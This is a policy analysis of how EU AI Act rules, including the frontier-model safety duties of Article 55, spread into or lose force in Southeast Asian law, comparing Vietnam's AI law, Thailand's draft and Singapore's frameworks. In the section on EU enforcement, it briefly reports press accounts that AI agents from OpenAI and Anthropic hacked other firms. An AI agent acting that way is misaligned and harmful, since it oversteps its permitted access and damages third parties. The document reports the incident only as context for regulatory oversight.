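# How AI safety rules spread into Southeast Asian regulation, and where they lose force

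## Southeast Asia's AI rules and the provisions they could borrow

Governments in Southeast Asia regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through voluntary guides and national strategies. Vietnam passed the region's first dedicated AI law in December 2025. Thailand and Indonesia were working on drafts in early 2026, and four countries had no AI instrument of their own. All eleven countries in the region belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which works by consensus and does not override national law. ASEAN released a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI a year later. Both are voluntary, so binding rules have to come from national governments.

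Those governments can draw on foreign examples. The European Union (EU) has a binding law that sorts AI systems into risk tiers and imposes stricter duties on the higher-risk ones. Singapore publishes voluntary frameworks and testing tools. Other governments combine borrowed provisions with rules of their own. Much of the borrowing concerns everyday uses of AI, such as hiring software, credit scoring and exam marking. A smaller set of rules covers the most capable AI models, such as a requirement that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A country can adopt the rules on everyday uses without adopting those on models, so the popularity of a template doesn't show how many of the rules on models reach Southeast Asian law or where the others are dropped.

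Southeast Asian governments differ widely in their readiness for AI. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, a 2025 analysis from a Washington think tank, cites a ranking of government readiness in which Singapore is 2nd in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Most of the country entries in the table come from Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, a survey that the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore published in February 2026, and the Philippine entry comes from CSIS. Where a government was still preparing a text, the last column gives the month in which this was reported, since some of these texts were due to advance during 2026.

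| Country | Main AI instrument | Binding or voluntary | Latest status known in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | AI Governance and Ethics Guide (2025) | Voluntary | Published |
| Cambodia | None specific to AI; a digital economy framework for 2021–2035 mentions it | Policy plan only | AI strategy in preparation (February 2026) |
| Indonesia | National AI framework, as a presidential regulation | Soft law in legal form | Drafted; signature expected in early 2026 (February 2026) |
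| Laos | None specific to AI; a digital economy strategy for 2021–2030 mentions it | Policy plan only | AI strategy in preparation (February 2026) |
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics | Voluntary | Published |
| Myanmar | None | None | AI strategy in preparation (February 2026) |
| Philippines | National AI Strategy Roadmap | Voluntary | Published |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, with the AI Verify testing toolkit | Voluntary | Published |
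| Thailand | Draft AI law | Binding if passed | Drafted; no date for passage (February 2026) |
| Timor-Leste | None; the Timor Digital 2032 plan does not mention AI | None | No AI instrument announced (February 2026) |
| Vietnam | AI Law (December 2025) | Binding | In force in phases from March 2026, over four years |

The Indonesian entry is the hardest to classify because a presidential regulation is a legal instrument, yet Fulcrum describes the planned content as a soft law or framework. How much of it will be binding depends on the signed wording. The survey finds that governments in the region have adapted the EU's risk-based approach more than any other international guidance, so the EU law is the natural place to look for provisions the region could borrow.

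### The two parts of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and contains two separate sets of rules. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose AI models "according to their capabilities". A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it. One model can be used in thousands of products.

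The two parts were also written at different times. The European Commission, the EU's executive, included the risk tiers when it proposed the law in 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Anyone who used the 2021 proposal as a template would therefore have had no such chapter to copy.

The Act bans the uses in its top tier outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next tier, high-risk systems, carries the main binding duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III lists the uses, which cover employment, education, law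 enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice, and Annex I lists the product laws. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and pass a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the legal requirements before anyone uses it. A third tier carries transparency duties, mainly for AI-generated content, and the Act leaves all other systems unregulated.

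The second part applies to models, whatever products they are used in. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

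Heavier duties fall on models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act supplies a shortcut as well: it presumes such capabilities when

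cumulative training computation > 10^25 floating-point operations.

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The threshold is a rough trigger for scrutiny because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend it as technology changes. A country that copied the figure without the power to revise it would have a rule that soon became outdated.

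A provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for AI, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it, according to the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Four substantive duties then apply, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces them in full:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
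- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluating models, "in particular prior to" their first release on the market, and for using outside testers where appropriate.

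The Act leaves the detail of all four duties to other documents. Until a formal European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Providers who neither follow the code nor meet a standard must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026. A government that copied Article 55 word for word would therefore impose four broad duties on providers, but it would still need an equivalent of the code and people who could judge whether a provider had followed it. It would also have to rewrite the definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the Union market.

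### What applies now and what the EU has deferred

The Act was designed from the start to apply in stages, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records a political agreement in May 2026, adoption by the Parliament on 16 June and by the Council on 29 June, and publication on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The final dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

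| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 | Applies |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
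| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a grace period to 2 December 2026 for older systems that generate content | Applies |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Deferred |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Deferred |

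The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same milestones. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

In the amending regulation, lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. According to the European Parliament's note, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard under the Act, on quality management. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only a handful of member states, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their official contact points, although the Act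 required member states to name authorities by August 2025.

Commentators disagree about how much else changed. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and merely bought Brussels time. The Future of Privacy Forum also observes that the core obligations survived intact, but it considers the AI Office's wider powers a visible structural shift. Both readings fit the text. Either way, the high-risk tier, the part of the Act that Southeast Asian drafters have adapted most, has no enforcement record for foreign governments to learn from and will have none before December 2027.

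The rules for models are further along. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission can request documents from model providers, obtain access to their models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider merely for refusing to answer a request.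 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates from two weeks before the powers began, sets out the procedure for such cases.

The Commission used them almost at once. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a news outlet the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They followed a run of security incidents at large AI laboratories. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites press reports that by October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other firms.

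Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, which gives a company some room to argue that the Act doesn't cover what happens during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and that formal proceedings could open before the end of the month. The EU has therefore begun enforcing its rules for frontier models, but it is unknown how well they will work against a company that resists.

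### A checklist of frontier safety provisions

Frontier safety provisions are rules aimed at the most capable models themselves. The EU text yields seven that another country could adopt:

1. **A category for the most capable models.** The law singles them out by training computation, by tested capability or by official designation.
2. **Notification.** The developer must tell an authority when a model enters the category or is about to.
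3. **Capability evaluation.** The developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, with adversarial testing, before release.
4. **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The developer must look for large-scale risks and reduce them for as long as the model is in development or use.
5. **Serious-incident reporting.** The developer must report serious incidents involving the model to an authority.
6. **Model security.** The developer must protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft and attack.
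7. **Powers over developers.** An authority can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order corrections, restrict access to the market and impose fines.

Duties on AI systems do not count, even if they resemble duties on models. The EU AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for high-risk systems (Article 73) and models with systemic risk (Article 55). Requiring a hospital to report a failed diagnostic tool gives patients some protection, but it does not reveal whether the underlying model can help an amateur attack a power grid. Likewise, a conformity assessment of a hiring program tests whether the program works as it should for its stated purpose, which is much narrower than searching for whatever a general-purpose model might be able to do.

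Item 1 matters most. Without a legal category for highly capable models, items 2 to 6 would bind nobody, and the powers in item 7 would reach only the companies that sell or use finished products. A country can adopt any of these provisions without having a frontier developer of its own. The EU's duties apply when a model is offered on its market, so they bind American companies, and a Southeast Asian law could work the same way. It is less clear whether a large developer would comply to keep a market much smaller than the EU's or would leave it.

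### How rules spread

Rules can spread from one country to another through four mechanisms. The first is pressure, in which a stronger state or a trading partner penalizes a policy choice. Fulcrum reports that under the trade agreement Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025, US tariffs on Malaysian goods return to 24 percent if Malaysia enters into preferential economic cooperation with "a country that jeopardises essential US interests". The clause does not mention AI rules, so it shows that this kind of pressure is available but leaves open whether anyone has used it to influence AI regulation.

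Governments competing for investment adjust their rules without being threatened, to attract companies or to avoid losing them to a neighbour. In 2024, according to CSIS, Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand and Microsoft announced $2.2 billion for Malaysia. A government that wants the next such project has reason to compare its draft rules with its neighbours'. It is hard to predict whether this will make rules stricter or looser, because some investors want few rules while others prefer rules they already follow elsewhere.

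Learning and imitation are easy to confuse because both can produce rules that resemble foreign ones. A government learns when it studies how rules work abroad and changes them to suit its own aims, as Vietnam did when it drew on the EU, South Korea and Japan and then reduced the number of risk categories. It imitates when it copies a respected model more or less whole, as Thailand did when it used the EU AI Act as the template for its first draft. Thailand's imitation later turned into learning when, after two quiet years, the agency in charge explained that the draft needed refining to fit local circumstances.

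The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to other countries. In its legal form, governments copy EU law. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, give the example of the EU's data protection regulation, which countries around the world accept as a model. In its market form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because that is simpler than running two versions of a product. A developer that tests and secures a model to sell it in Paris may well release the same model in Manila. Okolo and Raji also cite critics who argue that copied rules will fit developing countries badly because these countries differ from the EU in social norms, economic conditions and capacity to enforce. These objections apply to the legal form but have little force against the market form, which requires no action from the receiving government.

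The market form could do a good deal for frontier safety, but only for part of the checklist. Evaluation, mitigation and security (items 3, 4 and 6) are properties of the model or the company, so other countries benefit from them when they use the same product. Developers send incident reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to authorities in EU member states, but Article 55 does not require them to send copies to the Indonesian or Vietnamese governments. The power to demand documents or take a model off the market also stops at the EU's border. Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level", so a developer can comply without checking, for example, whether a model's safeguards work in Khmer or Burmese. A country that relies on the market form alone gets models that others have tested for the EU's risks, and it has no right to see the results.

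### Four points at which a provision loses force

A provision in a foreign statute can be lost at four points before it affects a developer. A government may leave it out of its own law. A rule on models will most likely be lost this way when drafters want only the risk tiers. A provision that appears only in a voluntary guide also counts as left out of the law, even if some companies follow the guide.

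A legislature may instead state the provision in general terms and leave the details to a later decree. Vietnam's law, for example, leaves detailed enforcement mechanisms to its implementation phases. Such delegation is normal in fast-moving fields, and the EU does the same with its code of practice. The provision loses force when a duty cannot operate without the decree and the decree is not issued or omits the duty.

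Rules can also be postponed. The text is complete, but its date of application is delayed, or a long grace period exempts systems already in use. The clearest current case is the EU's high-risk tier, whose duties the EU deferred because the standards and authorities they depended on were not ready. A country with fewer specialists that copies these duties will depend on the same kinds of standards and authorities.

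Last, a provision can apply in full and go unenforced, either because no authority has the powers or staff to act, or because an authority has both and does not use them. These cases look alike from outside, so it helps to look for concrete evidence such as a named regulator, a budget, a request for information, a decision, or a fine.

A provision counts as lost at the first point where it fails, since a rule that never entered the text cannot be delayed. The EU's high-risk duties therefore count, for now, as lost at the third point. The EU's seven frontier provisions have passed the first three points for models released since August 2025, and the requests of August 2026 and the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic are their first test at the fourth.

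## The view that the region is copying the EU's risk tiers

Vietnam has an AI law in force and Thailand has published a full draft, and both texts sort AI systems by risk. Those who hold the copying view see this as the legal form of the Brussels effect, in which governments in the region model their laws on the EU AI Act when they move from voluntary guides to statutes. In *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026), the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia takes the two texts as a sign that regulation in the region "is beginning to converge around common principles". The strongest evidence for the copying view is in the details of Vietnam's law, which resembles the EU Act in much more than the general idea of risk.

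### Vietnam's law as enacted

Vietnam's National Assembly set out three levels of risk in its *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (No. 134/2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 9, a high-risk system can cause significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, to public interests or to national security. A medium-risk system can confuse, influence or manipulate users because they don't realise they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. All other systems are low-risk. The medium-risk level is therefore about deception, whatever the size of the harm, and serves the same purpose as the EU's transparency tier.

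Article 10 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to classify the system's risk level before it goes into service. For the upper two levels, the provider must also compile a supporting dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. A deployer may rely on the provider's classification, but if it changes the system in a way that raises the risk, the two must reclassify it together. Authorities that find a mistake or a dishonest declaration can demand a new classification or suspend the system.

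Article 11 covers transparency. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on the audio, images and video their systems generate. Deployers must tell the public when AI content could mislead them about real events or people, and label deepfakes so that viewers can easily recognise them.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes. Under Article 13, a body that the state has registered or recognised must assess systems on a special list. Providers of other high-risk systems can assess their own products or hire such a body.

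The assessment checks the system against Article 14. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. They must explain to the authorities what the system is for and how it works in functional terms, but need not reveal source code or model parameters. Deployers must keep to the system's stated purpose and make sure a human can step in. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam, and if the system requires outside certification, they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

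Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 all end with a clause that leaves details to the government. On the day the law took effect, companies could read the requirements for high-risk systems but had no official list of which systems were high-risk.

### The decree and the high-risk list

Vietnam issued Decree 142 on 30 April 2026, and it took effect the next day. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the decree ties high risk to a system's potential impact, the sector that uses it, and either the number of people it affects or its links to critical infrastructure. To prevent over-classification, internal tools, office-support software, some back-end processing and systems for games, films or art can stay out of the upper two risk levels.

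Providers declare their own classification through a portal that automatically returns an identification code, so no official has to approve the classification before the system goes into use. As of early June, the portal hadn't launched, and the government had announced no other formal way to submit. The decree also accepts documentation that follows equivalent international standards, and a provider that has already written a data protection impact assessment can use it in place of the classification dossier.

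The list took longer. A draft of it had four broad groups, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*: systems that affect human rights, systems that affect public safety and security, systems in essential public-interest sectors, and systems whose effects are wide-reaching or hard to remedy. The final version, Decision 33 of 30 June 2026, is much more concrete. It contains 46 systems, as Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* reports, and Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026), gives 15 August as the date it took effect. Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), set out its six sectors:

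- Education: automated assessment, ranking of learners, monitoring of behaviour, and generation of teaching content from uncontrolled data sources.
- Ethnic affairs and religion: systems that automatically rank people's requests under the state's ethnic policies, rule on regulatory applications, stop benefits over suspected fraud, divide up budgets, or classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes.
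- Healthcare: AI-assisted surgical systems and autonomous surgical robots.
- Banking: systems that carry out electronic transactions or decide on credit autonomously.
- Judicial proceedings: certain large-scale biometric identification systems in public-interest civil cases.
- Transport: 31 categories, among them highly autonomous driving, traffic signalling and the control of critical transport infrastructure.

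Transport thus accounts for about two thirds of the list. Some entries cover individual airport functions, such as predicting conflicts between aircraft trajectories and automatically allocating airport slots and gates, according to Vietnam Briefing's *46 high-risk AI systems to face enhanced regulatory oversight in Vietnam*.

Tilleke & Gibbins point out that only systems on the list carry the high-risk duties, so the list matters more than the broad definition in Article 9. The six sectors don't include hiring software, so a program that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants isn't high-risk in Vietnam, even though it plainly damages people's interests. Many entries also apply only when the AI output is the sole basis for a decision and no human meaningfully reviews it.

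A foreign company that sells exam-marking software to Vietnamese schools would first find its product under education in the list and check whether the software's output alone determines the mark. If the entry applies, the list also specifies whether the company needs an outside assessor or may assess itself. The company would then write the dossier, notify the ministry, pass the assessment and name a contact point in Vietnam. A lawyer who knew the EU Act would find nearly all of these steps familiar.

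### Thailand's draft

Thailand began closer to the EU text than Vietnam did and has since moved away from it. The agency in charge is the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), under the digital ministry. In May 2025 it told a public session that its earlier drafts followed the EU framework and needed adapting to Thai conditions, according to AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). Those drafts were already two years old, so they predate the EU's final agreement on its chapter for general-purpose models.

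The principles that ETDA presented in 2025 did not list banned or high-risk systems and left both lists to regulators. A full draft followed in July 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins's *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the draft's release to 2 July, while Baker McKenzie's *Thailand draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026) gives 9 July, the day the formal consultation opened. Baker McKenzie counts four categories in the draft, and the table uses that count.

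| Category | What falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Subliminal manipulation; unfair large-scale discrimination that results from processing irrelevant data; other serious risks that a national committee announces | Nobody may deploy the system |
| High-risk | Systems that a royal decree designates because they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities | Providers: fitness for purpose, transparency, human control, fairness. Deployers: risk management, capable overseers, logs for six months, notice of unforeseen risks |
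| Subject to licensing | Systems that a further royal decree names | Notification, registration or a licence before deployment |
| Subject to transparency duties | Deepfakes, chatbots and generative AI | Developers: risk assessment and machine-readable marks. People who publish certain sensitive content: disclosure. Platforms: labels, reporting channels and a yearly summary |

The ban on discrimination from irrelevant data seems related to the EU's ban on social scoring, which also protects people from being harmed in one setting because of data from another. Other provisions have no counterpart in the EU's tiers. The national committee could set mandatory terms in AI firms' contracts with government agencies and critical infrastructure operators, and could require some of those customers to use AI systems that process data inside Thailand. Foreign providers would need a local coordinator,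 who would face unlimited liability in some cases under the draft.

The Thai draft also defines its high-risk tier differently. The EU lists uses, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, while the Thai draft names sectors and lets each sector's regulator ask for a designation. BSA (2026), the trade association of the enterprise software industry, objected that a harmless program could become high-risk merely because a power company runs it. It asked Thailand to adopt a single central list of uses instead, such as hiring, credit, healthcare and housing, which would be closer to the EU's approach.

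Several bodies would share responsibility for all this. The committee would announce bans and standards, a supervisory office could issue guidelines and order corrections, and sector regulators would fill in the requirements for their own fields. Tun-atiruj (2026) observes in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* that the draft leaves many of the key duties to future royal decrees and guidance. Vietnam had the same gap in its law in December 2025 and took about half a year to fill most of it.

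Thailand is at an earlier stage. The consultation closed on 14 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) lists processing the comments as the next step. ETDA must then consult other agencies and revise the text before the ministry can ask the cabinet to approve it in principle. The ordinary legislative process begins only after that approval. Rajah & Tann Asia estimates that the whole process will take six to 24 months.

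As of December 2026, Thailand's risk tiers exist only in a draft bill and have no legal force. The cabinet had probably not approved the bill by late October. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) covers the 39 bills that the cabinet had approved as of 20 October. Five of them were with the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, where a newly approved bill would normally go, but those five dealt with disability, a university, cannabis, start-ups and tourist accommodation. In mid-November ETDA was still promoting the AI bill as Thailand's first, according to Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026).

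### Signs of borrowing

Officials in both countries have acknowledged drawing on foreign rules. ETDA named the EU as the source of its early drafts. The Vietnamese minister responsible for the AI law named the EU and South Korea as models for its safeguards and Japan as the model for its promotion of the industry. The law deals with safeguards and promotion separately. Chapter II contains the risk levels and duties, and two later chapters cover computing infrastructure, a national AI fund, company clusters and start-up vouchers.

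Lawyers who compare the texts also find both similarities and differences. Baker McKenzie writes that many terms in Vietnam's law resemble those in the EU AI Act, but that the law also "contains many discrepancies and vague issues". Tilleke & Gibbins describes the Thai draft as modelled partly on foreign frameworks, especially the EU's.

Shared wording is better evidence of copying than general resemblance, because two governments can think of risk levels independently but are unlikely to write the same odd exception. Article 50 of the EU Act relaxes the duty to label deepfakes in artistic works, so that the label does not hamper the "display or enjoyment of the work". Article 11 of Vietnam's law relaxes the same duty for such works, so that labels do not obstruct their "display, performance, or enjoyment". Vietnam probably took this exception from the EU Act.

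Article 14 also lists the provider's duties in the same order as the EU's law: risk management, data, documentation and logs, and human oversight. Vietnam has kept a version of the EU's rule that public bodies must assess how high-risk systems affect people's rights. The rule is in Article 27 of both laws.

Vietnam's definition of an AI system matches the EU's almost phrase for phrase, but this is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Both descend from a definition already published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and Vietnam could have taken the wording from there. However, the OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, while the EU and Vietnam both include them in the definition itself, which suggests that Vietnam drew on the EU version. This comparison relies on an English translation, though,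 and a translator who had the EU Act to hand might have borrowed its phrasing.

### How far Vietnam's law matches the EU's

Vietnam is the better test of the view that the region is copying the EU, since its text is final and its list has been published. The last column of the table shows whether each difference changes what someone must do or only changes a label.

| Point | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI law | Difference |
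|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that infers outputs from its inputs | Nearly the same | Wording |
| Provider | Whoever markets an AI system or a general-purpose model under its own name | Whoever markets an AI system under its own name | Substantive |
| Number of tiers | Four, with prohibited uses at the top | Three, with prohibited acts in a separate article | Mostly wording |
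| Prohibitions | Nine specific practices | Broader acts, several of them already illegal | Substantive |
| Who decides what is high-risk | The legislature, in annexes; the Commission can amend the list of uses | The prime minister, by decision | Substantive |
| Who classifies a given system | The provider, against the annexes | The provider, against the list, with notice to the ministry for medium and high risk | Substantive for medium risk |
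| Who assesses conformity | The provider for most listed uses; outside bodies for some biometric systems and many regulated products | The provider, unless the list requires an outside body | Similar method, different products |

The number of tiers matters least, though commentators often mention it first. Baker McKenzie notes that Vietnam's law has no "unacceptable" tier, but Article 7 still prohibits certain acts, and a ban has the same force whether or not the drafters count it as a level of risk.

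The EU and Vietnamese laws both ban manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but their other bans differ. Vietnam also prohibits fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, along with any use of AI for something the law already forbids. Some of these additions protect the state, whereas several of the EU's bans restrain public authorities. Unlike the EU's law, Vietnam's has no specific ban on social scoring, on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, or on scraping faces from the internet.

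The EU prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race or religious beliefs. Vietnam's high-risk list includes systems that classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes, so an agency may use one that has passed its assessment. The Vietnamese entry isn't limited to biometric data, but where the two provisions overlap, a system banned in the EU could be used lawfully in Vietnam.

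Conversely, the EU treats employment, law enforcement and migration as high-risk fields, but they are not among Vietnam's six sectors. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants falls under the EU's high-risk rules even if a loan officer signs off on each decision, while Vietnam's banking entry covers systems that decide autonomously. A company there could therefore leave the high-risk tier by having a person approve the system's decisions, and regulators would have to judge whether that person actually reviews them.

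Vietnam requires more than the EU in a few places. Providers of medium-risk systems, such as customer-service chatbots, must file a notice with the ministry, while the EU requires no equivalent for its transparency tier. Vietnam also makes deployers of high-risk systems compensate people harmed by those systems even when everyone has followed the rules, which the EU Act does not.

Most systems on Vietnam's list must comply by 1 March 2027, nine months before the EU's rules for high-risk uses start to apply. If both dates hold, Vietnamese officials will apply a risk tier designed in Europe before any European authority does, which complicates the view of the EU as leader and Vietnam as follower.

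### Companies that adopt EU practice anyway

The market form of the Brussels effect doesn't depend on any of these texts. The EU Act covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, so a Thai or Vietnamese software exporter with European customers has to follow it whatever its own parliament does.

For high-risk systems, this pressure is still mostly anticipated. The EU has deferred its duties for these systems, so an exporter of credit-scoring software does not yet have to pass an EU conformity assessment, though it might prepare early.

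Marks on AI-generated content are a better case, because the EU's transparency duties already apply. The EU's rules, Vietnam's rules and Thailand's draft all call for machine-readable marks on images, audio and video. A developer that has built the marking for Europe can use it in Vietnam or Thailand at little extra cost. The EU also requires marks on written text, which Vietnam's rules and Thailand's draft do not, so a product that met the EU rule would do more than either requires.

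BSA's letter to ETDA shows what large suppliers want. Its members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. BSA asked Thailand to accept C2PA, an open technical standard for content marks, and warned that a separate Thai standard would raise costs. It also wanted Thailand to protect firms that follow recognised risk-management frameworks, and to replace a phrase in the definition of AI with the OECD's wording.

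All of this supports the market form's premise that global companies would like to do things once, but it gives less support to the conclusion that they will do them the EU's way. The risk frameworks that BSA named come from an American standards agency and the International Organization for Standardization, and C2PA came out of an industry coalition. BSA did cite the EU's approach to public procurement favorably, but its reason was that the EU's contract clauses are voluntary, while Thailand's would be compulsory. On data transfers, it named the EU's standard contractual clauses as one acceptable basis among several, alongside ASEAN's own model clauses. The letter is also evidence only of what companies ask for, whereas the market form is a claim about what they ship.

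Vietnam's decree may strengthen the market form more than any lobbying letter. The decree accepts documentation written to equivalent international standards, so a provider that has a technical file for its European product could try to reuse it in Vietnam. Legal borrowing and commercial habit would then reinforce each other. How often this happens will depend on what the ministry counts as equivalent.

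### Influence without close copying

Someone who holds the copying view can concede most of the differences and reply that the EU could influence Vietnam's law without being copied closely, since countries rarely adopt another's law whole. On this view, Vietnam built its law from parts the EU supplied: separate duties for providers and deployers, a short list of uses that need checking before sale, a conformity assessment with two routes, and labels for synthetic media. Vietnam chose different entries for the list but kept the EU's structure. ETDA's decision to rework its drafts is also consistent with this reply, since the new version still has bans, a high-risk tier and marks on generated content.

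I find the reply's main point hard to deny. Without the EU Act, Vietnamese law would very likely not include the exception for artistic works.

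## The view that Singapore's voluntary approach sets the pattern

Outside Vietnam, governments in the region still mostly offer companies voluntary advice on AI. The case for Singapore as the region's model is that much of this advice derives from Singapore's own work. Singapore published its first framework in 2019, led the drafting of ASEAN's guide, and built testing tools that ASEAN now holds up as examples. If that is right, a law like Vietnam's adds duties to an approach that Singapore developed, and counting only statutes would miss most of what has spread.

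### What Singapore asks of firms

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), wanted to give companies more certainty and so encourage them to use AI, as PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework (First Edition)* (2019) explains. The framework is "not legally binding", according to Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). It starts from two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework (Second Edition)* (2020) has four parts, which cover the following work inside a firm:

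- **Internal governance.** The firm decides who answers for its AI systems and trains those people.
- **Human involvement.** It estimates how likely a system is to harm someone and how badly, and then decides how much control a person should keep.
- **Operations management.** It checks where its data came from, looks for bias, and monitors the system after launch.
- **Communication.** It tells people when it uses AI and gives them a way to ask questions or contest a decision.

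Software that recommends shoes does little harm when it is wrong, so it can run by itself ("human-out-of-the-loop"). A program that suggests a diagnosis could do serious harm, so a doctor makes the decision ("human-in-the-loop"). In between, a person supervises and can take over, as a driver does in a partly self-driving car ("human-over-the-loop"). In Singapore, the firm alone decides which level of oversight to use. In Vietnam, officials can overrule a provider's classification of its own system.

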